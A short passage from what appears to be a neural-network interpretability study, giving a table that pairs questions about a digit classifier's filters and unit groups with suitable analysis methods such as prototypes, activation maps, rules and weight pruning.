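Despite these weaknesses, the study gives a good idea of when each method is useful.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Which small pattern does an early filter respond to most strongly? | A prototype for one position |
| Where is a filter active for each digit? | Average activation maps |
| Which classes share a group of units or positions? | Rules |
| What do the units in a group have in common? | A group prototype, checked against real images |
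| Does a class have several visually different forms in the network? | Rules followed by group prototypes, or several varied class prototypes |
| Does the network need a group of units to recognise a class? | Cutting the weights, compared with cutting the largest ones |

For a single first-layer filter, looking at its nine weights may be more informative than either a prototype or rules.
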